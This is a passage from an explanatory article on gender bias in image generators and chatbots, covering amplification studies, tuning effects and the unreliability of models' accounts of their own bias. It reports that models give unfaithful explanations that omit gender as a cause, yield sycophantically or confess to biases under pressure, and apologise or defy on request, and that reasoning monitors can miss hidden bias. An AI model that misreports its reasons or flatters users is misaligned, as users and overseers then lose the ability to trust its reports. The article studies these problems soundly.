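An average can also hide increases in gender imbalance for some occupations and decreases for others. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1.8 million LAION-5B pictures, covering about 150 occupations. The model amplified the imbalance for 56 per cent of occupations, roughly matched it for 22 per cent and reduced it for 22 per cent.

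Designers, for example, were more gender-balanced in the output than in the data, and coaches were about as balanced in both. Teachers were nearly balanced in the data but not in the output. The imbalance among aides reversed direction, the kind of case that Seshadri and colleagues excluded.

The 56 per cent is probably too high as an estimate of what the model adds, because Friedrich and colleagues didn't separate captions that state gender from those that don't. They also selected training pictures by their similarity to the prompt, not by the words in their captions. If the similarity measure links engineering with men, as CLIP did in the researchers' own association test, it could select too many men and make the data look more imbalanced than they are. This second error would lower the estimate, and the study can't show whether it was larger than the first.

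### Settings that change bias after training

A trained diffusion model's bias can vary with its sampling settings, which control how the program turns noise into a picture. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied only these settings. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and small models they had trained on deliberately imbalanced data, including a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men.

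One setting, the guidance scale λ, exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. In the small models, raising it made the output more biased. The output could be less biased than the training data with low guidance and few steps, but it was more biased than the data with high guidance.

An idealised calculation shows why. If guidance worked perfectly, it would raise the prompt's effect on the odds to the power λ:

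odds of a woman = odds without the prompt × (factor by which the prompt changes the odds)^λ

Suppose half the pictures made without a prompt show women, and the word "lawyer" alone would lower that to 40 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3. With λ = 2 the odds become 4 to 9, or 31 per cent women, and with λ = 3 they become 8 to 27, or 23 per cent. Real generators follow this formula only loosely, but they shift the share of women in the same direction.

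The number of denoising steps also mattered. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of Stable Diffusion's pictures that showed men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent, so the share that showed women fell from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 77. Each figure is based on hundreds or thousands of pictures, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The pictures' quality score stopped improving well before the bias stopped rising, so a moderate number of steps could give slightly more women without lowering quality.

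Roos and colleagues suggest that generating an image in few steps introduces numerical errors, which sometimes lead to a rarer result instead of the most common one, though they didn't test this directly. They think images made with a very large number of steps best reflect what the model learned. If so, Stable Diffusion had learned an even stronger link between lawyers and men than its images made in fewer steps showed.

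The lawyer result covers only one occupation, and it can't show amplification because the researchers didn't measure the share of women in comparable training pictures. But it means auditors comparing two generators should report the settings, since a difference between default settings could look like a difference between models.

### When the inner signal and the answer differ

Bias can also change inside a network as information passes through its layers (successive stages of calculation). *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) studied this in four models that read pictures and answer questions about them. The researchers generated pictures of faceless or hidden figures in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures for each, and a person discarded any that revealed the figure's gender.

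When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always gave gender-neutral answers, and the fourth mentioned a gender in a minority of cases. The researchers then asked each model to guess "male" or "female".

To look inside, they divided each picture into patches, as the models do, and translated each patch's numbers at each layer into the space the model uses for words. They then found the 20 closest words on a list of male and female terms:

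score = (number of female words − number of male words) / 20

The score runs from −1 to 1. A picture's score is the average over the 5 per cent of patches with the strongest lean. The table compares the middle layers with the answers.

| Occupation | Women among US workers | "Male" guesses, range across the four models | Lean in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | Male |
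| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | Male |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% | Female |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% | Female |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% | Female |
| Make-up artist | 98% | 12–40% | Female |

For hairdressers and babysitters, the inner signal was female but the answers were mostly "male". In occupations like these, the female signal built up in the middle layers, then fell sharply near the final layer and sometimes became male. For nurses and make-up artists, it weakened but stayed female. Male signals lasted through to the final layer, and no occupation had a male inner signal but mostly "female" answers.

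Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, doesn't seem to create this pattern. In the one model the researchers tested both before and after tuning, the late drop was already there beforehand, but milder. The drop also seems specific to pictures. When the researchers gave a model only the name of an occupation such as nurse or florist, the female signal grew stronger in the late layers.

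A score like this could reflect something that has no effect on the answer, so the researchers changed the signals directly. Removing the gender direction from the middle layers made "female" answers rarer, and adding a female direction turned a "male" answer into "female", while a random change of the same size didn't. This is good evidence that the signal influences the answer, although the researchers haven't found exactly what suppresses the signal. They also haven't tested how much the scores depend on their method of translating patches into words.

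The pictures give no evidence of gender, so the model's internal lean towards "female" for a hairdresser is as much a stereotype as a "male" guess. A neutral description can hide either one, so an audit that checks only the descriptions could miss them. A company that used the model's internal representations to search or rank pictures could pass on the bias even if every written answer were neutral.

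### What safety filters remove

Filters meant to reduce sexual content can also reduce the number of women. In the GLIDE experiment, the model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI had set the filters to catch as much as possible. The filters deleted about 5 per cent of the data, and most of the deleted pictures didn't break the company's rules.

The overall loss of women looks too small to explain the result. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common in the captions, cuts of 14 and 6 per cent would have left a split of about 48 to 52. The losses may have been heavier among pictures of women in business, or guidance may have exaggerated a small shift. OpenAI hasn't published enough figures to tell, but the example shows that a modest change in the data can come with a much larger change in the output.

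A filter on finished pictures can have a similar effect. Suppose a generator makes 500 harmless pictures of women and 500 of men. If a filter had the error rates that Leu and colleagues found for CLIP-classifier on web photographs, women would make up 45 per cent of the pictures it let through.

Some developers filter training pictures with a program that scores how beautiful each picture is. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) cites a finding that one such program, LAION's, scores pictures of women higher than pictures of men. Filtering for beauty could therefore increase the number of women in the training data while favouring a certain kind of portrayal.

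Filtering a model's training data doesn't necessarily stop it from producing the filtered content. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 still produced nudity in response to a standard set of inappropriate prompts, even though its developers had retrained it on filtered data.

### What later tuning changes

Developers can also try to erase nudity from a model after training. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that its own method and nearly all the others it tested removed female nudity more effectively than male nudity. According to the paper, this is because Stable Diffusion links the word "nudity" mainly with women, so a method that targets the word mostly affects pictures of women.

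Erasure can also remove more than intended. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that one method, SalUn, which had learned from unsafe pictures, treated the whole human body as nudity and damaged ordinary body features as well. Neither paper counted the women in images generated after erasure, so they don't show whether it changes how often women appear.

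Tuning images for quality has changed the gender of the people in them. In the study that found PickScore made women more sexualised, Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested prompts that left gender open, such as "a photo of a doctor". They chose starting noise that would produce a person of a particular race and gender, then adjusted it to raise the score from a reward model. More than 39 per cent of the women became men when the reward model was ImageReward, and more than 26 per cent did when it was CLIP. CLIP was also used to classify the gender of the people in the pictures, so some of these changes may be less visible to a human viewer.

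The reward models' scores help explain the shift. When the researchers compared nearly identical pictures, the models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. But they also scored men higher for many mostly female jobs, and never scored women higher for a mostly male one.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) tested the effect of tuning more directly. The researchers trained one reward model to prefer men and another to prefer women, then used each to tune the same video generator. Each time, the generator's bias shifted toward the gender the reward model preferred. Because both runs started from the same model, the reward models' preferences must have caused the difference.

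### Will generated pictures make future models worse?

People post generated pictures online, where developers collect new training data. If a model exaggerates a bias and its successor learns from those pictures, the bias could grow with each new model. This is plausible, but it depends on models exaggerating the bias, and the work on matched captions suggests that they often do so only slightly.

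In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested one round of this loop. They replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the photographs in two captioned collections with pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the same captions. They then trained new models on each mixture, including a version of CLIP, trained on about 2.8 million image-caption pairs, and two models that write captions.

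For the captioning models, the researchers hid gender words and measured how easily a classifier could still guess the person's gender from the rest of the caption, compared with captions written by people. Neither model's score showed a clear trend as generated images replaced real photographs. One started at 3.6 with only real photographs, peaked at 5.1 and ended at 3.5 with only generated images. The other rose from 3.6 to 7.6, then fell to 2.2.

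In one of the CLIP tests, the gap between how well the model found pictures of women and of men narrowed as the share of generated pictures rose. But the gap between age groups widened in one test, and one captioning model's skin-tone bias score rose from 1.1 to 3.1.

The improvement for gender may not last. Chen and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which could have made gender harder to learn, and newer generators draw faces much better. The models they trained also analyse images rather than generate them, so the experiment did not test what happens when image generators are trained on generated images.

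In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) trained Stable Diffusion on its own pictures of 1,000 captions, repeated this for ten generations, then tested it on ten occupations. The pictures generally shifted toward women, even in occupations where women were already a large majority, and the colours became more vivid with each generation. When the researchers toned down the colours after every round, most of the gender shift disappeared.

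This drift in one direction differs from amplification because it would worsen the imbalance for receptionists but reduce it for engineers. The result also shows that a change with no obvious connection to gender, such as stronger colours, can alter who appears.

The evidence for a harmful loop is somewhat stronger for text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, then on five rounds of biographies it had written itself. They scored how unequally the model recognised women's and men's professions, with higher scores meaning more bias. In one version of the experiment, the model wrote each biography by continuing the opening words of a real one. In the other, it saw three complete examples first.

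| Training round | Bias, real openings | Bias, complete examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before the model's quality visibly falls. The first round supports this conclusion, since bias rose while scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The later rounds are less clear. With complete examples, bias fell almost to its starting level, but by then the model did no better than random guessing on the knowledge test, so the fall is hardly an improvement. Training on the human biographies had also raised the bias score, from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as the first round of generated biographies did.

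None of these three experiments measured sexualisation, and their results may not carry over to it. Chen and colleagues assumed that people ask generators for the same kinds of pictures already online. On CivitAI, however, users mostly posted pictures of women, and the site rated most of those NSFW. Adding such pictures to a dataset could make it more sexualised because of what people chose to make and share, even if the generator amplified nothing.

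## Why a model's account of its own bias can be wrong

In November 2025 TechCrunch reported two conversations in which users believed they had caught a chatbot being sexist. In one, a developer was using Perplexity, an AI search service, for work on quantum algorithms. She asked whether it was ignoring her instructions because she was a woman, and it replied that it had doubted a woman could have done such work. Perplexity said it could not verify the conversation. In the other, a user showed ChatGPT a joke posted online. ChatGPT attributed it to a man, and continued to do so after she gave evidence that a woman had written it. When she accused it of misogyny and pressed it to explain, it produced a long confession, saying that its bias came partly from the mostly male teams that build such models.

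The wrong guess about the joke's author is weak evidence of bias, because it comes from a single conversation. The repetition adds less evidence than it seems to, because once a model has written "he", that word is part of the text it continues from, so its later guesses aren't independent of the first. Showing the joke in fifty new chats, with clues that the author is male in half of them and female in the rest, would reveal much more.

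The confession is evidence of what ChatGPT writes when a user accuses it of misogyny. The developer's case depends almost entirely on a similar reply.

### What happens when a user asks why

When a user asks "why did you do that?", the model receives the whole conversation and writes a likely continuation. Its answer depends on that conversation, including how the question is worded, and on everything it learned in training, including a great deal of human writing about bias in AI. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that producing this answer is another run of the model. He calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

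A model can even explain a decision it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and had them reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and couldn't have made a different secret choice in each run. Yet when later asked what it had chosen, the model gave answers spread across all ten options. Once an answer was in the conversation, the model stuck to it in about 99 per cent of cases, and its explanations fitted that option.

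The experiment is artificial, since a real answer does have causes inside the model. But it shows that a model can give a fluent, consistent reason even when there was no earlier decision to explain.

Chance causes a similar problem in ordinary answers. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60 per cent and "she" 40 per cent, and the random draw produces "he". An accurate explanation would mention both the probabilities and the draw, but chatbots usually give a reason that makes "he" seem the only possible result.

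Sarkar argues that an explanation can't reflect the process behind an answer if the model has no access to information about that process. However, while writing its explanation, a language model processes the earlier text again or reuses stored results from it, so some of the calculations behind the first answer are still available. Researchers are studying whether models can report on these calculations, and a user can't assume that a particular explanation does so.

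### Leading questions and sycophancy

The wording of a question can suggest the answer. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a chat in which Google's Gemini wrote a story about a surgeon who was a tall, lean man. The user asked why it assumed the surgeon was a man. Gemini blamed "a subconscious bias on my part" and apologised.

In an exchange on Gigamonkeys, a personal website, GPT decided that "she" was the paralegal in the sentence "The paralegal married the attorney because she was pregnant". When the user asked only how it had determined this, it answered that the paralegal was the subject of the sentence and didn't mention gender. The two examples involve different models, so the comparison is only an illustration, and either explanation could be wrong. Swapping the two jobs would be a simple test of GPT's explanation. If GPT still picked the paralegal when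 the attorney was the subject, grammar couldn't be the whole reason.

Accusing a model of bias is a particularly bad way to investigate it, because models tend to say what the user appears to want to hear, which is known as sycophancy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models pick the better of two chatbot replies. In one condition, he then calmly told them they had picked the other reply. Nine models almost always corrected him, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 per cent of trials. In another condition, he described their choice correctly but openly pressured them. Among the 13 models with usable results in this condition, the median model gave way 91 per cent of the time.

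In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first argued that reply B was better because it tried to steer the discussion toward a solution. When told that it had preferred A, it argued that A was stronger and that B was a confusing tangent. People do this too. When Wu secretly swapped the replies that 50 people had chosen, they failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps, and some justified the reply they had rejected.

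Choosing between two similar replies is partly a matter of taste, so a model can easily change its choice when challenged. Models stick to factual claims and advice more often. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on questions about subjects such as health, law and history, and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, but validated the user in 85 per cent, for instance with praise or an apology. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59 per cent of those the model kept its original claim. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, compared with 40 per cent for a small DeepSeek model.

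An apology is therefore a poor sign that a model has changed its answer, let alone that it has found a fault in itself. Neither study tested accusations of sexism, so they can't show how often a model confesses to a bias it doesn't have. That rate matters because it determines how much a confession is worth:

odds of bias after a confession = odds before × (chance of a confession if biased / chance of a confession if not biased)

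If a user presses so hard that a model would produce a confession 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was biased, a confession is no evidence of bias. If a neutral question drew a confession from 30 per cent of biased models and 10 per cent of unbiased ones, a confession would triple the odds that the model was biased. A researcher could estimate how often unbiased models produce false confessions by accusing models of things they hadn't done.

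### Stock phrases and unseen training data

The blog AI Weirdness did something similar for fun. In new chats with no history, it accused ChatGPT of having given terrible advice, such as hiring a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained that it had given too much weight to the giraffe's charisma and commanding height. It also apologised for supposedly advising the user to trade a cow for three beans, and suggested that "a subconscious bias toward narrative archetypes" might have been responsible.

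Gemini had used the phrase "subconscious bias" about the surgeon. In the beans case, there was no earlier advice that bias could have affected. People write this phrase when they admit to prejudice, and a model can produce it wherever an admission seems called for.

ChatGPT also apologised for telling the blogger to plant her radishes too late, which it hadn't done either. It explained that it had given general advice better suited to crops such as tomatoes, which would sound plausible to a gardener. The chatbot might have been playing along with the absurd stories, but that wouldn't explain why it apologised for such an ordinary mistake.

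Many chatbot answers that describe the model as sexist give its training data as the cause. This is plausible in general, but a model can't look through its training examples to check. Researchers needed special software to measure the gender balance of LAION-400M, and no chatbot runs a comparable analysis before it answers. Developers don't have the full answer either, because the strategies that models learn in training are inscrutable to them, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

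ChatGPT's remark about male-dominated teams has the same weakness. It repeats a common criticism of the technology industry that may well be fair, but it doesn't explain how a team's makeup led to a wrong guess about one joke.

### When a different model drew the picture

The chatbot that answers a question about a picture may not have generated it. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, describes a chat model such as GPT-5.5 that rewrites the user's prompt and passes it to a separate image model. Suppose the user with the engineer's portrait asks why the woman is wearing a low-cut top. The chat model can describe the prompt it wrote, if that text is still in the conversation, but it has no access to the calculations that turned the prompt into a picture. If it can read images, it can look at the finished portrait and suggest a reason, as anyone else who saw the portrait could.

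The rewritten prompt is better evidence than the chatbot's explanation. Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can read it in a field called "revised_prompt". If the user asked for "a woman working as an engineer" and the revised prompt contains "a glamorous engineer", the chat model added "glamorous". If the revised prompt describes only a woman at a workbench but the image shows her in a low-cut top, the top must have come from a later stage, most likely the image model. This comparison narrows down where the change was introduced, but doesn't explain why either model behaved as it did.

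Microsoft tells developers that its version of the service rewrites prompts partly to produce more diverse images. A chatbot that attributes an unexpected woman or man in an image to the image model's training data might therefore be wrong, because the rewritten prompt could be the cause.

Earlier pictures in the same chat can also affect later ones, according to Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*. A user checking whether the top was a fluke should therefore make each matched request for a woman or a man in a new chat.

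### Grok's statements about itself

People can rarely check a chatbot's explanation of itself against what its owner says. One chance came in August 2025, when X briefly suspended Grok's account and users asked Grok what had happened. Grok gave several answers. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports one in which Grok wrote that the suspension followed its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Other replies mentioned technical bugs and X's policy on hateful conduct. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, a reply in French attributed the suspension to a post about homicide rates by race, and one in Portuguese suggested bugs or mass reports from users.

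Elon Musk, who owned X, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it. His version isn't conclusive, because he had an interest in playing down the row and X gave no official explanation. More than one of Grok's explanations could be partly true, since anger at the Gaza post might have led to mass reports. But a user who saw only one of these replies couldn't have known that Grok was giving other people different reasons. X made the decision to suspend the account, so Grok had no inside information about it unless someone supplied it as text.

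The consequences were more serious in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok's sexualised pictures of real people. Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates reported in the New York Times (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Several news organisations then published headlines saying Grok had apologised or admitted to lapses in its safeguards.

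Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) explains that Grok wrote the apology because a user asked for a "heartfelt" one. When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok's reply included advice to log off for anyone who couldn't handle innovation. *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (Lorenz, 2026) also found that Grok sounded remorseful in some replies and defiant in others. The tone depended on the request, so neither the apology nor the non-apology was evidence of what xAI, Grok's developer, thought or planned, and Reuters later changed its headline.

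The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* reports that when Reuters asked xAI itself for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". The journalist Casey Newton told Lorenz that he sympathised somewhat with reporters who had nothing else to quote. But presenting the chatbot's text as a statement suggested to readers that someone at the company had accepted responsibility.

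Grok had also written that it was "urgently fixing" the problem. Yet Techdirt notes that on 6 January, WIRED counted at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes. X announced restrictions eight days later, but Grok's earlier text gave readers no reliable information about them. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the pictures came from Aurora, a separate image generator paired with Grok, so the model that wrote the apology did not draw them.

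### When a model's account is right

A model's admission of bias can still be true. The apology that Grok wrote on request cited a failure of safeguards, and outside investigators reached much the same conclusion. Language models are trained on a good deal of research on gender bias, so a general statement such as "I may have relied on a stereotype" will often be correct. However, such a statement describes a common pattern and does not show what happened in a particular conversation.

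A model's more specific claims about its own bias are more likely to be wrong, because models differ in the direction of their bias. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) showed ten models short phrases in the style of a young child and asked them to imagine the writer. Some phrases were stereotypically feminine (a favourite doll) and some stereotypically masculine (a Superman figure). A model scored 0 if it always gave the writer the stereotypical gender and 1 if it always gave the opposite one. The table shows the scores for four of the models.

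| Model | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases | Would "I tend to assume a male writer" be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | No clear lean either way |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.16 | 0.39 | No, it leaned toward girls |

All ten models scored below 0.4 on both kinds of phrase, so an admission of relying on stereotypes would have been true of all of them. But the familiar admission of assuming that people are male would have been true of only three. For Mistral Small 4, it would have given the wrong direction of bias, and a developer who acted on it could have made the imbalance worse. The result applies only to this task, and the same model may have the opposite bias when it writes about surgeons.

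A model's account of its own behaviour is more reliable when the cause is written in the text it is working from. In one version of his experiment, Shkolnikov put a secret choice and the reason for it into the conversation, and the models reported both correctly when asked later. A system prompt is also part of the text a model works from, which is why users can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat it accurately.

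In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that xAI's chief engineer then blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change. This in effect confirmed that the instruction was real. Without such confirmation, a user could ask for the system prompt in several new chats and see whether the wording stays the same, because an invented prompt is likely to vary. Even an accurate quotation shows only that an instruction was present. To find out whether it changed a particular answer, someone would have to run the same request without the instruction.

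## Testing explanations against behaviour

Repeating a request with one thing changed can also test a model's explanation of its own choice. Suppose a model recommends a man over a woman for a job and gives his greater experience as the reason. A tester swaps only the candidates' genders and asks again. If the model now recommends the less experienced candidate, now described as a man, gender probably influenced the choice and the explanation left it out.

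In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a highly intelligent, compassionate man of 54. Candidate B was a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders but kept the ages and skills the same, it chose the woman, now Candidate A, 70 per cent of the time, so Candidate B's share fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

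The explanations never gave gender as a reason. Most cited skills or character, and many cited age. One explanation attributed the choice of the 26-year-old woman to her problem-solving, while another, after the swap, attributed the choice of the 54-year-old woman to her experience. Each sounds sensible, so a recruiter who read only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

Testers usually have another language model judge whether an explanation gives gender as a reason. Searching for gendered words isn't enough, because almost any explanation about a woman contains "she".

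### Comparing influence with mention

A score for many prompts has to cover the cases where gender made no difference as well as those where it did. Suppose a tester tries 200 prompts, each in a version for a woman and a version for a man, with these invented results:

| | Explanation mentions gender | Explanation doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender changes the answer | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Gender doesn't change the answer | 10 | 160 | 170 |
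| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The simplest score is the share of the 30 changed answers whose explanations mention gender, which is 20 per cent. But as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, point out, a model could get a perfect score of this kind by repeating the whole prompt as its explanation. They recommend the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no facts, here influence and mention:

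phi = (6 × 160 − 24 × 10) / √(30 × 170 × 16 × 184) = 720 / 3,875 = about 0.19

A phi of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned gender in exactly the cases where it changed the answer. A phi of 0 would mean that they mentioned it equally often whether or not it mattered, so that a mention told the reader nothing. (A negative value would mean they mentioned gender more often when it didn't matter.)

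A value of 0.19 means that the explanations contain a little information about whether gender affected the answer, almost all of it in the explanations that mention gender. Gender changed the answer in 15 per cent of all the prompts, in 38 per cent of those where the explanation mentioned gender and in 13 per cent of those where it did not. A user therefore learns almost nothing about whether gender mattered from an explanation that leaves it out.

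Phi also depends on how often gender changes the answer. If the explanations mentioned gender at the same two rates (20 and 6 per cent) but gender changed only 1 per cent of the answers, phi would fall to about 0.06. Siegel and colleagues found a similarly low rate of change when they inserted random adjectives and adverbs into common-sense questions. In one dataset, only 1.4 per cent of the insertions changed the answer of the model they examined. When changes are rare, unnecessary mentions lower phi sharply, so concise explanations score better than thorough ones. Testers should report the two mention rates along with phi.

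Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations. However, the true reason for a correct answer to a common-sense question usually sounds good too, unlike a sexist one. The researchers warn that tests using such questions could overestimate faithfulness if models tend to conceal reasons people would disapprove of. Small models do badly even on these questions. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) measured phi scores near zero in two small models before any training to improve their explanations.

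### The original test for hidden social bias

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) began this line of research and was one of the first studies to document unfaithful explanations from language models. According to Matton and colleagues, Turpin's group adapted the Bias Benchmark for QA, a set of questions about two people who differ in a trait such as gender or race. The text doesn't contain the answer, so an unbiased model has no reason to pick either person because of that trait.

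Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying, which could make either person a slightly more plausible choice. A model that relied on a stereotype could then cite this evidence instead, and the researchers found explanations that hid the bias this way.

Their version has 2,592 questions, and researchers still use it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) relabelled the people in the questions "Person 1" and "Person 2", because the model that wrote the altered questions often mixed them up. Such a mix-up could make a faithful explanation look unfaithful.

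Matton and colleagues used 30 of Turpin's questions to measure how strongly each fact in a question affected a model's answer, then compared this with how often the model's explanations cited that fact. The correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. With so few questions, the margins of error overlap too much to rank the models. A prompt that encouraged models to avoid stereotypes didn't make their explanations more faithful.

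The researchers also found that an explanation can be misleading even when the answer is fair. One question involved a white woman and a Black man, and GPT-4o usually answered that it couldn't tell which of them was meant. When the researchers removed race and gender, it usually picked the person who had been asking about prices. The question was no clearer, so race and gender had apparently made the model more cautious. Its explanations never mentioned them. This caution may be a good result of safety training, but a user would still get the wrong reason for it.

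### Gender in hiring, loans and admissions

Newer models show the same kind of omission in realistic decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers. Each model wrote out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before deciding. The researchers' software generated a list of factors that might affect the decisions, such as gender or the tone of an application, and made paired versions of each application.

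They called a factor an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and was cited in the reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. Even dismissing gender as irrelevant counted as citing it.

| Task | Models with an unmentioned gender bias | Advantage for women, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
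| University admissions | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |

Every gender bias missing from the explanations favoured women, so an explanation that cited bias against women would have had the direction wrong. The hiring test covered only software engineering, so the result might differ for nurses or chief executives.

To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85 per cent of the secret biases and correctly flagged none of the open ones. The individual figures are less convincing than the consistent direction of the results across models and tasks, because about a third of the detected biases of all kinds had a 95 per cent interval that included zero.

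A model can also pass this test by reasoning more openly, even if its decisions are no less biased. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics much more often than the other models, so few of its biases counted as unmentioned.

### Relied, discarded or unmentioned

An explanation can mention a factor and still deny that it mattered. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) therefore sorts reasoning into three classes. Reasoning is "relied" if it gives the factor as at least part of the basis for the answer, "discarded" if it mentions the factor but doesn't use it, and "unmentioned" if it leaves the factor out. If the factor did change the answer, only "relied" counts as faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues would have counted the "discarded" cases as mentions, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable.

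The researchers tested 12 models that process both text and images. In one test, the models had to judge whether the person in a celebrity photograph was blond. Blond hair is more common among the women in the collection, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. Most of the models were less accurate when this shortcut gave the wrong answer, as it does for a blond man. The largest Qwen model, for example, was right in 82 per cent of those cases and 92 per cent of the others. Yet 11 models never reported relying on gender, and the twelfth did so in only 1 per cent of cases.

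The same models' explanations mentioned another shortcut much more often. When the models had to tell land birds from water birds, which often appear against matching backgrounds, their explanations mentioned relying on the background in 41 to 94 per cent of cases.

The hair test compares photographs of different people, which weakens it as evidence of unfaithfulness. Blond men may be harder to classify for reasons other than gender, such as shorter hair, and a model that didn't use gender would be right not to mention it. Editing each photograph to change only the person's gender would show more clearly whether the model uses gender.

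Balasubramanian and colleagues also planted cues in questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason were much more likely to report relying on the cues than the other models, which almost never did. Even the reasoning models reported written cues more often than visual ones, and almost never reported being influenced by an object's position on the left or right.

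The researchers suspect that models' explanations mention a cue that influenced an answer when the cue sounds like a reasonable basis for it. They haven't tested this, but it fits the results for both the birds and the hair. If they are right, a sexist reason would be among the least likely to appear in an explanation.

Another warning sign is reasoning that supports one answer but abruptly ends with the other. These reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, and they sometimes occurred when the model never mentioned the cue in its reasoning. A tester could look for them, although they were less common with visual cues.

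### Biased answers without biased statements

Models often give biased answers without making openly sexist statements in their reasoning, so someone who monitors the reasoning for such statements can miss the bias. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) studied five open models on four gender bias tests in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, its opposite and an answer such as "cannot be determined". The last was always correct, and the researchers counted the other two as biased.

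Three of them labelled 257 reasoning chains by hand for seven features, one of which was logical soundness. They then trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to 27,308 more chains. Openly biased statements were just one of five behaviours that occurred with biased answers. In other cases, the model:

- picked an answer at random or against its own reasoning
- exploited the grammar of the question
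- contradicted or replaced part of the prompt
- appealed to an outside authority, which might not be a valid one.

Logically sound reasoning was about as common with biased answers as with correct ones. The only behaviour associated with correct answers was recognising that the question didn't give enough information. That association is nearly true by definition, because the label required the model to choose "cannot be determined" for that reason.

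Openly biased statements appeared only on the newest of the four tests, which came out after the models' training data ended. Pearman and colleagues suspect the models had seen the older tests in training and had learned to avoid such statements there. The absence of openly biased statements on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence about how a model reasons elsewhere. The exact proportion of each behaviour is uncertain, because the labellers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.63) and two of the classifiers missed the researchers' accuracy target.

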